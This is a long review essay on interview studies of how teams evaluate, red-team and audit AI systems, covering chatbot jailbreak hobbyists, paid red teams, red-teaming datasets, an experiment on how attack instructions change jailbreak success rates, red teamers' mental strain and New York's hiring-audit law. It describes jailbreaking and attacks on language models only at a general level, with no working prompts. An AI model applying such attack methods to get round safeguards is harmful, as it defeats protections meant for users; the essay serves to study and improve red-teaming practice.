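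### Test results that teams cannot use

Teams that build products on language models may not know what to fix even after a careful test. In early 2025, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who build or evaluate such products, at organisations ranging from tiny start-ups to Fortune 500 companies. Most used another company's model through an interface that takes in text and returns text. Seventeen of the 19 had trouble turning test results into improvements, a problem the researchers call the "results-actionability gap".

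One participant worked on case-management software with a chatbot that answered questions from customers' own documents. The team chose to measure "groundedness", or how far those documents supported each answer, because colleagues objected to it less than to any other measure. The participant then asked what the team would do if the score was 0.5. The best reply was that they would "monitor for trends", and nobody would say whether a bad score would lead them to withdraw the product.

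The bank's loan assistant can show why such a score is hard to act on. Suppose a customer asks about the fee for repaying a loan early. The software searches the bank's documents, puts the passages it finds into a prompt together with some instructions, and sends the prompt to the language model, which writes an answer. A second model then compares the answer with the passages and scores it. A low score could have at least three causes:

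- The search missed the page about fees, and the model filled the gap from its general training.
- The search found the page, but the instructions asked for a full answer and the model added details of its own.
- The answer was a fair paraphrase, and the scoring model misjudged it.

Each fault needs a different repair. An engineer can try to tell them apart by pasting the right page into the prompt. If the answer is now correct, the search probably caused the error. If it is still wrong, the engineer can change only the instructions. Van der Maden and colleagues recommend changing one thing at a time, but this can be slow. Every trial needs repeating because a model may answer the same question differently each time. Several faults can also combine. One participant said that a failure might come from a combination of six things, and that finding the cause took a whole separate set of tests.

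Complaints from users can be just as hard to trace to a cause. Another team asked various people to try a chatbot that supported training, and a young Black woman found it patronising. The team had not noticed this and accepted that they had to act, but she might have been reacting to the chatbot's tone, the character it played, the length of its replies or the order in which it presented things.

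Twelve of the 19 participants began with "vibe checks", trying out the product and judging it by feel. Earlier researchers had treated this as a stopgap until better measures arrived. Van der Maden and colleagues argue that it may be a necessary adaptation to language models, because users can reasonably disagree about what a good answer is. They want researchers to help teams make these judgements more systematically. They specialise in how people use computers and are recommending methods from their own field, which is some reason for caution. The patronising chatbot is a stronger one, because the team did not notice the problem with its tone until someone outside the team pointed it out. Seventeen participants collected feedback from users, but many doubted that they could learn enough from thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

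Large companies have trouble with testing too. Van der Maden and colleagues cite an earlier study of Microsoft by Nahar and colleagues, who found that only 36% of teams had proper ways to evaluate products built on language models.

### Deciding in advance what must not happen

Even with better diagnosis, the case-management team could not have known whether to withdraw its chatbot until the company decided how bad a result it would accept. Ideally, a company makes that decision before anyone sees the score. Safety engineers in fields such as aviation make similar decisions using hazard analysis, which means working out in advance how a system could cause harm.

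Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners for *From Plane Crashes to Algorithmic Harm* (2023). They asked how the practitioners managed social and ethical risks, and for their first reactions to two kinds of hazard analysis. Failure mode and effects analysis examines how each part or step of a system could fail and what would follow. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the losses people want to avoid and examines how the system's controls, including the people who run it, could allow them. The researchers concluded that both methods could usefully structure risk assessment in machine learning, but would be hard to fit into the industry's fast pace. First reactions are limited evidence, because a method can sound sensible and still be too much work in practice.

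One of the 19 people van der Maden and colleagues interviewed had used STPA. This data scientist listed the things that must not happen, turned them into hazards, and turned the hazards into requirements for the product. Each test checked a particular requirement. At the bank, one loss to avoid would be a customer borrowing more than they can repay because the assistant misstated the cost. The hazard would be an answer that gives the wrong interest rate. The requirement might be that the assistant quotes rates only from the current price list, and the test would consist of several hundred questions about rates.

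If that test fails, the team knows which requirement the assistant has broken and why it matters. The team may still have to work out whether the search, the instructions or the model was responsible, but it will already have decided that a wrong rate is unacceptable. The same data scientist had seen colleagues receive serious findings late, launch the product anyway and promise to fix the problems afterwards, but nobody ever paid for the repairs.

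### Incentives, skill and access to the model

Engineers in these studies often did not do work that they considered important. Incentives are the most likely explanation when the neglected work is fairly easy. For example, collecting users' feedback about failures requires little specialist skill and no access to the inside of a model. Yet it was the least frequent of the eight practices in the survey by Gao and colleagues, and about 13% of respondents never did it. Gao and colleagues suggest that many developers see it as outside their job. Incentives also explain why 22 of the 28 organisations in the Microsoft study had no plans to assign anyone to AI security, although all 28 called it important.

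Lack of skill was a more immediate obstacle to defending models, since several of the engineers Mink and colleagues interviewed misunderstood how the attacks work. But those engineers learned what their work required. If companies required models to be tested against attacks before release, more engineers would have a reason to learn how to run the tests. A training course without that requirement might have little effect.

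In other cases, engineers lack a proven method. One participant told van der Maden and colleagues that the available evaluation frameworks were all academic and that nobody had tested them in a product. The 2026 review by Deng and colleagues finds that companies use more toolkits and guidelines than they once did, but few of these fit a particular product, industry or way of working.

Access matters most to developers who build on someone else's model. A team that rents a language model can change the prompts, search and some settings, but usually cannot retrain the model or inspect the data behind it. Developers who download a model can fine-tune it, but they still depend on what its makers disclose. In the survey by Gao and colleagues, poor documentation of models and datasets tied with staff shortages as the obstacle respondents agreed with most strongly. The ranking deserves little weight,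 however, because nearly every obstacle on the list drew agreement from between 64% and 87% of respondents.

Lack of access can't explain the older findings. Three-quarters of the people Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed had collected data from scratch, and Mink and colleagues recruited people who had built predictive models or gathered data for them. These engineers could usually examine their own data and models, but they too missed faults and left models undefended. The bank's engineers can examine every record used to train the loan model, but not the data used to train the assistant's language model. They can still read a sample of the assistant's answers each week, and agree before launch which failures would make them withdraw it.

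## Interviews with red teamers

Companies and governments describe red teaming as a way to find out how an AI system can cause harm before the public does. *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024) cites a promise of "internal and external testing" before release, one of the voluntary commitments by leading AI companies that the White House published in July 2023. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Milton and colleagues, 2024) quotes a definition that covers harmful capabilities, harmful outputs and threats to infrastructure. Two of its authors lead red-teaming work at OpenAI and Microsoft, and the paper acknowledges that non-disclosure agreements often hide the practice from researchers.

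Ren and colleagues cite a survey of leading specialists in artificial general intelligence in which 98% agreed that companies should bring in external red teams, among other checks.

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that this purpose is narrower than the original one. Military red teams challenged the assumptions behind a plan. An AI red team that worked the same way would first ask whether a problem needs AI at all, and would examine the people and software around a model as well as the model. At the bank, it would ask whether an assistant should answer questions about loans. They did no interviews, but their argument helps in judging what red teamers say about their work, because a team that starts after the product is finished has little chance of raising that question.

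### People who attacked chatbots for fun

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, people began posting "jailbreaks", conversations in which they had got round a model's restrictions. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people involved in December 2022 and January 2023, when formal red teams for language models barely existed. They first approached the most active people in online discussions, then asked each interviewee to suggest others. The participants included machine-learning engineers, professors, an artist, a professional security tester and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm.

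The interviews lasted nearly an hour on average. After the first one, the researchers began asking participants to share their screens and demonstrate an attack. One interviewee later helped analyse the transcripts.

Participants had no agreed name for what they were doing. Six called it "prompt engineering", four "red teaming" and four "prompt injection", while others preferred words such as "alchemy" and "spellcasting". One distinguished ordinary prompting, which gets a model to do what the user wants, from red teaming, which gets it to do something its creators did not want. Many participants said curiosity or play was a major motive, and some also hoped to make the models safer.

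Inie and colleagues define red teaming by five features drawn from these accounts. Red teamers explore the limits of a model, have no malicious intent, work by hand, build on one another's discoveries, and have an "alchemist mindset", a willingness to experiment without understanding why something works. Three of these features partly reflect how the study was designed. The researchers recruited people who shared their attacks openly, so they were likely to find cooperation and good intentions, and they chose to study manual attacks. The definition therefore fits paid work less well than it fits an online community of early 2023, whose members chose their own targets and could stop whenever they liked.

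### Paid red teams in China

The red teamers Ren and colleagues interviewed in China had much less freedom. They were 26 on average, and more than half had been red teaming for under a year. Their teams had four to 50 people.

Eleven participants said that red teaming started only after developers had built the software, and four said it sometimes started just before release. Traditionally, a red team attacks a system and a separate blue team defends it, but several participants did both. One spent the day reading about new threats, planning and running simulated attacks, and writing suggested fixes. Combining the roles may produce more practical suggestions, but it also means the person looking for faults has to think about how hard they will be to fix.

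Lists of sensitive keywords set the scope of some tests. At a large social media company, one participant worked on a system that wrote comments under users' posts. Four people each monitored a different part of the list, and their discussions never went beyond the assigned words. Another participant, an outside expert testing a government chatbot, received a list of four to five thousand terms from government agencies and companies that monitor online opinion, and his task was to see whether the chatbot would repeat any of them. At the bank, a test based on such a list might catch the loan assistant using a banned word, but it would miss a polite answer that led a customer into unaffordable debt.

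When the interviewers asked whom the work protected, the answers were vague. One person mentioned people who easily believe others, another mentioned teenagers, and a third said "only consumers" of the company's shopping platform. Few had used any research on the product's users to decide which harms to look for. Eleven of 15 interviewees had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the ones available, which they described as inaccurate or unsuited to their needs.

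The five university researchers were freer to choose their questions, and two of them said they reported their findings directly to regulators. According to Ren and colleagues, company red teamers rarely did this, because their employers preferred to avoid regulators' attention.

### How companies limit their red teams

Ren and colleagues describe three organisational dynamics that make red teaming less effective: resistance, inertia and what they call "mediocracy".

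Resistance occurs when a red team finds a serious fault and the organisation refuses to fix it. One participant's team tested weather prediction software and found that they could interrupt its basic functions and make it produce false disaster warnings. Managers were pleased at first and thought the warnings might attract attention on social media. Once they understood that the fault lay in the system's design, they became furious and ordered the team to stop. The participant said, "They want the blue team to win."

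Only this participant's account is available, and Ren and colleagues are inconsistent about whether the angry people were managers or clients. Stopping a test can be reasonable if the test is disrupting equipment people depend on. But another participant told a similar story, in which his boss hinted on the fifth day of a test that the red team should let the blue team win to avoid trouble later. Both men worked for firms that test other companies' systems and can lose clients over unwelcome findings.

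Inertia occurs when a red team finds little because it looks in the wrong places. It differs from resistance, which stops a finding from changing the product. A university researcher said that red teamers who know how developers trained a model tend to look for faults in that training and become less creative. The manager of the expert testing the government chatbot told the team to use its imagination and avoid any strategy already described online, because the engineers would have fixed those faults. The team would therefore have missed any that the engineers had not fixed.

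Ren and colleagues use "mediocracy" to mean doing just enough to satisfy a regulator. An engineer at an online shopping company said her employer put shareholders first because violations were common in the industry and regulators were unlikely to single it out. To avoid being the least compliant company, it would aim to be "the second least". This is close to symbolic compliance, although the company fixed some of the worst problems.

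At least one team, which was developing a psychological therapy chatbot, did better by arranging for a human counsellor to contact any test user who showed signs of distress. The participant who described this considered it a duty, because those users were helping the company.

Only a few people described each dynamic, and the keyword lists partly reflect Chinese rules on online content. Time pressure is less likely to be specific to China. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) cites several earlier studies to support the claim that red teaming competes for time within release cycles, much as fairness work does. Ren and colleagues recommend starting red teaming early in development, when changes are cheaper and the red team is less likely to seem disruptive. A company would still need to test the finished product, because later changes can introduce new faults.

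### How researchers choose what to test

Much red teaming relies on datasets of prompts or conversations meant to provoke unsafe answers. Developers run a model on a dataset and count how often it fails, so the people who compile the dataset influence what many later tests can find. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 12 people who had created such datasets and 10 who had reused them.

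Of the 22 participants, whom the researchers call AI practitioners, 17 were students: 15 doctoral students, one undergraduate and one high school student. Another was a postdoctoral researcher. Only three came from industry, although the researchers had invited 16 people from there. The study therefore provides little evidence about company red teams. It does cover an important source of public test material, since 39 of the 107 projects the researchers identified came from universities alone and another 34 from universities working with companies.

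Before each interview, the researchers read the participant's papers and dataset descriptions where these were available. They could then ask about particular decisions, which made it harder for people to give an idealised account of their work.

People who reused a dataset usually kept its categories of harm and seldom questioned them. One participant noticed that most of the more than 100 labelled harmful actions in a dataset were rewordings of the same few. Another removed 100 prompts about copyright because he disagreed with their labels. Those who made their own datasets had to choose what to include. A team studying stigma collected examples from people and papers, then kept only those that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States.

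Participants also found it hard to decide when an attack had succeeded. One was working abroad and could not tell whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the local law differed from that of his home country. Another pointed out that a model may answer a dangerous request with instructions that are wrong or fictional. Some teams would count that as a successful attack because the model complied, while others would count only an answer that someone could use.

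Most teams could not check every answer by hand. In one competition, participants produced more than two million conversations with models. Researchers therefore often use a second language model to judge the answers, even though it may score the same prompt differently each time. Eight of the 22 interviewees used some human evaluation, and most of those eight had no particular criteria for choosing evaluators.

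Here too, participants often did not specify who might be harmed. They generally assessed risks to an average user, without considering children or older people separately. None had worked on red teaming with an expert from outside computer science, though one said that only a professional could judge certain dangerous answers. Nineteen of the 22 studied single exchanges, so their tests would miss harm that develops over a long conversation. At the bank, for example, a customer might ask the assistant six reasonable questions and gradually receive bad advice.

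Alvarado Garcia et al. and Ren et al. separately reached similar conclusions about users. But both groups specialise in how people interact with computers, and a red teamer trained in security may not see user research as part of the job.

### An experiment on instructions

Both studies suggest that the people who set the scope of a red-teaming exercise largely determine what it finds. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) test part of this claim with an experiment in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*.

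They first reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 with human attackers and 190 automated. The instructions ranged from a single line to more than 500 words. One exercise told people to "make the AI behave badly", while others defined several categories of harm.

For the experiment, the researchers took instructions from five real exercises, run by Anthropic, Meta, the UK AI Security Institute, the security company Gray Swan and the South Korean university KAIST. A language model rewrote each one at three levels of detail to name loss of autonomy, physical harm or psychological harm. For physical harm, the broad version named only that category, the intermediate version specified loss of life, and the narrow version added a particular means of causing it.

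This produced 5 × 3 × 3 = 45 sets of instructions. The same language model then wrote 100 attacks for each set and used them against five target models, for a total of 22,500. A different model scored the responses on a ten-point scale, and the researchers counted a score of six or more as a successful attack. After they removed cases in which a target had failed to respond properly, 20,812 remained.

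| Harm named in the instructions | Broad | Intermediate | Narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical harm | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological harm | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
| All three | 18.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% |

Attacks made under narrow instructions succeeded least often for loss of autonomy and physical harm but most often for psychological harm. Feffer and colleagues suggest that a precise target helps an attacker focus, unless the target is too restrictive or the model has strong defences against it.

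The choice of harm affected the success rate almost as much as the choice of target model. In the researchers' statistical analysis, a typical change of harm multiplied the odds of success by about 1.24, and a typical change of target model by about 1.31. These changes would raise a 17% success rate to about 20% and 21%, respectively.

Other features of the instructions were associated with success. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4% when they did not. Attacks succeeded less often when the instructions defined harm (15.1%) than when they did not (18.7%), and less often with medium-length instructions than with short or long ones. However, the researchers did not vary these features independently. Examples and definitions came with the five original texts, so some other difference between those texts could explain the results. The main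 patterns appeared again when the researchers used a leading commercial model as the attacker and then as a target.

The experiment supports a weaker version of the interview claim. Instructions changed how often attacks succeeded, but the four features in the analysis accounted for only about 6% of the variation. The attackers were language models rather than people. A person with a keyword list might notice an unrelated problem and report it, or ignore it because the manager had asked only about keywords. The main measure was the attack success rate, which does not show how many different kinds of harm an exercise uncovered.

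Red teamers will probably miss harms outside the scope of their test. Feffer and colleagues recommend that organisations publish their red teams' instructions with the results, or at least describe them if the full text could help someone misuse a model. If the bank's red team reports few failures, the manager who decides on the launch should read the team's instructions before concluding that the assistant is safe.

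### The strain of handling harmful material

Red teamers may spend hours getting a model to produce violence, abuse or racism, and then have to read and describe the results. Between June and August 2023, *AURA* surveyed 67 people who handled harmful content and interviewed 22. Most were content moderators or data labellers, but nine of the survey respondents and seven of the interviewees did red teaming.

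One red teamer read white supremacist blogs to learn how the writers used language, then discussed the material with colleagues. Zhang and colleagues describe the effect of such work as moral injury, the lasting distress that can come from acting against one's own values. They found that the better people were at making a model produce harmful output, the worse they could feel about themselves. Another red teamer liked working from a ready-made list of prompts because it was reassuring not to have thought of them. A fixed list can therefore protect testers, though it limits what they can find.

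The survey results were less alarming than some of the interviews. On average, respondents rarely had nightmares or intrusive thoughts, and their sleep quality was between fair and good, though people with longer exposure to harmful content tended to sleep worse. Red teamers spent a median of 15 hours a week on such content, while 61% of all respondents spent 30 to 40 hours. But the survey included only nine red teamers, and it could not reach people who had already left because of the strain.

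Access to psychological support also differed between studies. Everyone in the *AURA* survey had access to professional help such as therapy, and five of the nine red teamers had used it. Ren and colleagues found that most of their participants' companies offered no formal psychological support, and one participant said that staff had to look after their own mental health. The *AURA* researchers recruited partly through technology companies and their contractors, which may have favoured employers that took mental health seriously.

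Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, argue that employers should treat red teamers' mental health as a workplace safety issue. They compared red teamers with actors, therapists, conflict photographers and content moderators, but did no new interviews. They report that OpenAI recommends mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent in its account of its external red teaming. They also report that red teamers in an Anthropic study felt positive about their tasks, so not everyone who does this kind of work finds it a strain.

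Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, measured the effects of red teaming on 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, a group that often faces prejudice about its abilities. Each person spent up to 45 minutes trying to make a chatbot express that prejudice and completed psychological questionnaires before and after.

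Participants' distress and negative mood both rose. The average rise in distress was slightly larger than the standard deviation of the individual changes, which researchers usually count as a large effect. Participants also became more conscious of stigma and thought less well of their group's standing, but their own self-esteem and positive mood did not change significantly. Five had reactions that worried the researchers, such as a pounding heart or shame. Yet 14 of the 20 wanted more time for the task, and many felt they were helping to protect others.

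These participants were not professional red teamers, and the researchers had excluded volunteers who showed signs of trauma. The study had no comparison group doing an equally demanding task without offensive material. Participants completed the second set of questionnaires straight after the session, so the results cannot show how long the distress lasted. Kim and colleagues still provide evidence that a single session can upset people, which supports what red teamers say in interviews.

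Companies could reduce the strain by automating more of the work, but one of the participants in China pointed out that people still have to label harmful material to train the automated tools. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) warns that full automation could also leave red teamers unable to oversee the tests properly. Feffer and colleagues used only language models as attackers, but they still had to read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm when they reviewed the results.

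### Who gets the work

Ren and colleagues argue that companies often give red teaming to people with little authority. In one government project, six junior red teamers faced a blue team of 17 senior engineers. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. A junior employee or intern may struggle to insist that a senior engineer's design is unsafe, especially just before a launch.

The researchers also report that women increasingly do the most unpleasant work. One woman said most of her company's red teamers were men when she joined. She said men who were uncomfortable testing for AI-generated pornography moved to other work or resigned, and managers gradually gave the task to women, whom they considered less likely to leave. The claim depends mainly on her account of one company, and 15 of the study's 17 participants were men, so it shows how such a division of labour can arise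 but not how common it is.

People who do this work through crowdsourcing platforms may have even less protection. *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025) describes them as often working alone, without the training or psychological support that technology companies may offer their own staff.

Choosing red teamers for their personal background can also harm them. One *AURA* participant did not want "a team full of white guys" testing a product, but worried about the long-term effect on people who repeatedly see insults aimed at their own group. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study used their experience of discrimination to design realistic tests, and the same material hurt some of them. A company that wants this knowledge can let people refuse particular topics without penalty. Another *AURA* participant suggested asking new staff what they were comfortable with and offering them other assignments.

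## Interviews with auditors

A bank employee, a firm hired by the bank or an independent journalist could each audit the loan assistant. They might look for the same faults but would see different evidence and report to different people. Four interview studies published between 2022 and 2024 describe how such auditors work, and a study from September 2026 tests what happens when AI assistants do part of the job.

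### Three kinds of auditor

For *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini listed 438 people and 189 organisations involved in AI auditing or related work. They held ten interviews, mostly with leaders of audit firms and of companies' own audit teams, and surveyed 152 people, 56 of whom had worked on an audit. They classify auditors by their relationship to the company whose system they check.

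Internal auditors work for the company whose systems they audit. In principle they can examine its code and data, question its engineers and make sure the problems they find get fixed, but the public rarely learns the results. Amazon's review of a planned hiring algorithm is an exception. It made headlines in 2018 because the company abandoned the algorithm after finding that it discriminated against women.

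Paid outside auditors work under contract, so their access depends on what the client agrees to. Two academics audited software for screening job candidates under a contract with its maker, pymetrics. They examined the code and tested the software on deliberately biased data. Several pymetrics employees co-authored the published paper, and many researchers signed an open letter criticising the company for marketing the work as a third-party audit.

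Independent auditors, such as journalists, academics and campaign groups, have no contract with the company they audit. They usually work from a system's outputs or from data they gather themselves. ProPublica did this when it showed that COMPAS, a program for predicting reoffending, wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones.

In the survey, 58% of paid outside auditors and half of the independent auditors reported lacking the access they needed to data or to the technical parts of a system, while no internal auditor did. These groups were small, since the survey included only 12 internal, 16 paid outside and 11 independent auditors. Internal auditors have other difficulties. An auditor who led audits at a social media company said the risk and compliance department was the safest place for the team but also the worst, because everybody hated working with it.

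### What companies do with the findings

Auditors ranked companies' reluctance to be audited and the cost of an audit as their two biggest obstacles. Several interviewees told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that company lawyers preferred not to know whether a model discriminated, because a company that knows about a problem may have to fix it or answer for it in court.

Four in five auditors had recommended a change that the company did not make. This figure does not show how often companies reject advice, because it would include an auditor who had only one recommendation in fifty turned down. The auditors' unmet needs are more informative. Of the 43 who answered, 28 lacked a commitment from the company to fix problems within a set time, and 23 lacked the power to require changes before release.

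Auditors also vary in what they check. About 77% assessed a system's accuracy and fairness, but 51% looked at whether people had a way to report harm. Only 7% used a standardised framework, so two audits of the same system could cover different things. Outsiders can seldom compare audits. When the researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their process, seven supplied some documentation and four supplied results. Several said confidentiality agreements with clients kept them from sharing.

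Almost all respondents (95%) wanted the law to require audits, 53% only for high-stakes systems and 42% for every AI system. Auditors would gain customers from such a law, but most respondents were not auditors. Respondents split almost evenly over whether the law should define an audit. Liz O'Sullivan, who ran the audit firm Parity, feared that without a definition, dishonest firms would rush to sell meaningless audits. Cathy O'Neil, who ran another audit firm, feared that a definition would be too narrow.

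Raji and Buolamwini have published well-known audits, and respondents named both among the best auditors in the field. They are therefore partly describing their own profession, though their findings about rejected advice are not favorable to it.

### Which stages of an audit lack tools

*Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) combines 27 interviews with a review of 390 audit tools. The researchers interviewed 35 practitioners at 24 organisations, including technology companies, government agencies, universities and newsrooms. They counted software, checklists, databases and statements of principle as tools, and sorted them by the stage of an audit they support.

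| Stage | What the tools help auditors do | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Harms discovery | Find systems and harms worth investigating | 43 |
| Standards | Decide what to check a system against | 184 |
| Transparency infrastructure | Use access that a company provides | 12 |
| Data collection | Gather evidence without the company's help | 42 |
| Performance analysis | Measure or explain a system's behaviour | 116 |
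| Audit communication | Present results to a wider audience | 2 |
| Advocacy | Press for a response to the results | 13 |

Some tools count towards more than one stage, so the numbers add up to more than 390. Few tools help auditors find out who is being hurt, and hardly any help them get a response to their results. Interviewees wanted more help with these stages, though a low count alone does not prove a shortage, since an auditor can communicate results in an ordinary report. Interviewees were not always satisfied with the stages that had many tools. The standards tools, for example, included 75 statements of principle or similar documents, and some interviewees found such material too vague to use.

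Difficulty getting data was among the auditors' most frequent complaints. One auditor at a campaign group said that companies usually give access only to people willing to say nice things about the technology. For-profit companies had built three-quarters of the transparency tools, and the companies that provide access can also restrict it or charge more. Some companies ask auditors to explain their purpose in advance, which gives the company a chance to prepare.

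Many independent auditors therefore write scrapers, programs that copy information from websites. Scrapers break often. They can also expose auditors to legal action, because an American anti-hacking law might treat breaching a website's terms as a crime. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were studying its advertising with data that users donated.

One journalist nevertheless preferred to work from outside. The journalist thought that inside access could be a trap because the company controlled what auditors saw, and that it was a system's outputs that affected people. A journalist could have volunteers ask the bank's loan assistant the same question, then compare its answers. This might show that the assistant gives some customers worse advice, but not whether the search, the instructions or the language model caused the problem. An internal auditor could trace the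 cause but might need the bank's permission to tell anyone outside.

### Companies that enlist users as auditors

Some companies ask users of their algorithms to look for harmful behaviour. Deng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, interviewed 12 practitioners at nine technology companies who had tried this. The practitioners had used focus groups, paid online workers and buttons that let users report a bad result. The researchers then worked with 11 of the 12 on designs for a better process.

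Most interviewees had turned to users because their own teams missed problems. One team invented fictional customers to help imagine other people's experiences, but found that the characters reflected what the team already believed. Finding the right users was also hard. Japan and Korea dispute the name of the sea between them, and an American company with few Asian employees struggled to recruit people from the two countries to judge its labels for it.

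Combining the answers caused another problem. In ordinary crowdsourcing, a company often discards the answers of someone who keeps disagreeing with everyone else, but in an audit that person may have noticed a harm that the others could not see. If 39 of 40 people who test the loan assistant find its explanation of interest rates clear, a majority vote would pass the explanation even if the fortieth, who speaks little English, mistakes a variable rate for a fixed one.

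Managers still wanted figures. When one practitioner could give only "a complex story" rather than a percentage, a product manager called it distracting and counterproductive. Six of the 12 interviewees mentioned the risk of bad publicity, and one recalled users who had posted a model's worst output on social media instead of reporting it to the company.

Eight interviewees said companies give some users' complaints priority over others'. One expected the business team to put a large group of researchers from a major institute ahead of a single user from a community college, even if both raised concerns about the same product. User audits can therefore widen the search for harm while the company still decides which harms get priority. Deng and colleagues did not interview the users, who might have explained why some of them preferred to go public.

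### What New York's hiring law requires

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and in force since July 2023, was the first law to require independent audits of commercial AI systems for bias. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues sent 42 invitations and, between July 2023 and January 2024, interviewed 17 people who worked with the law, mostly auditors and others selling related services.

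The law applies to employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" to help choose whom to hire or promote. As Groves and colleagues describe it, such an employer must do three things:

- have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year
- publish the results on its website
- tell candidates that it uses the tool.

An employer that does not comply can face a penalty of $500 to $1,500 a day. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of these, but not age, disability or religion. The company that sells the tool has no duties under the law.

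The main measure is the impact ratio. An auditor first works out each group's selection rate, the share of its members whom the employer moves on to the next stage. The auditor then divides that rate by the rate of the most selected group:

impact ratio = selection rate of one group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose the bank uses a tool to choose which job applicants to interview, and 300 people apply. To keep the example short, all of them are Black or white.

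| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 150 | 74 | 49.3% | 1.00 |
| Women | 150 | 62 | 41.3% | 0.84 |
| White applicants | 200 | 96 | 48% | 1.00 |
| Black applicants | 100 | 40 | 40% | 0.83 |
| White men | 100 | 50 | 50% | 1.00 |
| White women | 100 | 46 | 46% | 0.92 |
| Black men | 50 | 24 | 48% | 0.96 |
| Black women | 50 | 16 | 32% | 0.64 |

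American employers commonly use a "four-fifths rule", under which a ratio below 0.8 suggests disparate impact, where a practice disadvantages a group whether or not anyone intended it to. The bank passes when the auditor looks at sex and race separately, but the auditor has to combine the two to see how rarely the tool selects Black women.

Some tools give scores instead of selecting people. The auditor then compares the share of each group that scored above the median.

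One auditor objected to the choice of comparison group. In traditional disparate impact analysis, analysts choose the protected group before looking at the data, whereas here the comparison group is whichever group turns out to have the highest selection rate. A small group can then distort the whole table. If eight Asian men had also applied to the bank and six had got interviews, their 75% rate would become the benchmark for the combined groups, and white men's ratio would fall from 1.00 to 0.67.

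Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the bank could publish the ratio of 0.64 for Black women and keep using the tool. Other discrimination laws still apply, and one interviewee pointed out that a published audit could support a lawsuit or an investigation. But another thought that a rejected candidate would face an impossible burden of proof.

### Where New York's auditors depend on their clients

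Each employer decides whether the law applies to it. The law covers a tool only if it replaces or "substantially" assists human judgement. That depends on how recruiters use the tool as well as on how it works, so two employers could buy the same product and reach opposite conclusions. One interviewee said the first hurdle was often a client asking whether an audit was worth paying for.

An employer that wants an audit may not have the data for it, because the seller of the tool often holds the records. Sellers worry about revealing trade secrets or personal information, and some have confidentiality agreements with the employer that restrict sharing. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive" with a seller to get the records. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, also list data requirements and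 reliability among the law's problems. They work for Eticas, which sells software for these audits.

Records may also lack candidates' sex or race. Some clients wrongly believed that a tool could not be biased if they had never collected this information. The city's rules forbid auditors to guess it, but interviewees said that people still inferred it from names. One client assumed that half its candidates were women because about half the American population is. If the bank made the same assumption about its 300 applicants and the 136 it selected, men and women would have the same selection rate, and so an impact ratio of 1.00, even if the tool were biased.

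The choice of records matters as much. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to gain access to a system, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. One interviewee told Groves and colleagues that an auditor could easily pick records that made a client look excellent, but said their own firm would not. Leaving ten rejected Black women out of the bank's sample would raise Black women's selection rate to 40% (16 out of 40) and their impact ratio from 0.64 to 0.80.

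A sample can end up biased even when nobody intends it to mislead. Some clients released only a little data at first and gave full access after the early results looked bad. Checking a surprising result is sensible, but if clients look for more data only when they dislike the first result, errors in their favour will tend to go uncorrected.

Auditors also depend on clients for income. An auditor is legally independent if they have no financial stake in the tool or the employer's success, but the employer still normally pays for the audit. Most of these auditors would count as paid outside auditors under the 2022 survey's classification. Proposals to audit frontier AI companies also raise the question of who should pay.

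Groves and colleagues found people selling four kinds of service: preparing a client for an audit, carrying it out, advising on how to correct bias, and certifying that someone else had done the audit properly. Several sold more than one. Two interviewees said other services brought in more money than the audit, which a client needs only once a year. An auditor who hopes to sell advice later has a reason to keep the client happy.

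Interviewees disagreed about whether close ties between auditors and clients were a problem. Two pointed out that American law forbids financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Another said that working closely with clients improved the data and therefore the audit. Some employers had another department of their own organisation do the audit and considered it independent.

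In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) propose instead that the client run the tests and submit evidence, which the auditor would check against published criteria. They argue that auditors are more impartial when they are not judging their own tests. They have performed New York audits for the firm BABL AI, so they know the practical difficulties but also have a commercial interest in the method. Their method would leave the client in control of much of the evidence, and they accept that direct testing by the auditor may protect better against rubber-stamping.

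Employers publish their own audit reports, and the city keeps no central collection. When a report is missing from an employer's website, a job-seeker cannot tell whether the employer uses no such tool, decided the law does not apply, skipped the audit or did not publish it. Student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024).

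Groves and colleagues conclude that the law failed to create an effective system of audits. Some of them had submitted comments while the city was writing its rules, so they were not neutral observers. They also interviewed mainly auditors, and sellers might describe the disputes over data differently. But the law sets no minimum ratio and places no duty on sellers, and neither fact depends on the interviews. Even auditors who disagreed about their own role agreed that employers had too much freedom to decide whether the law applied to them.

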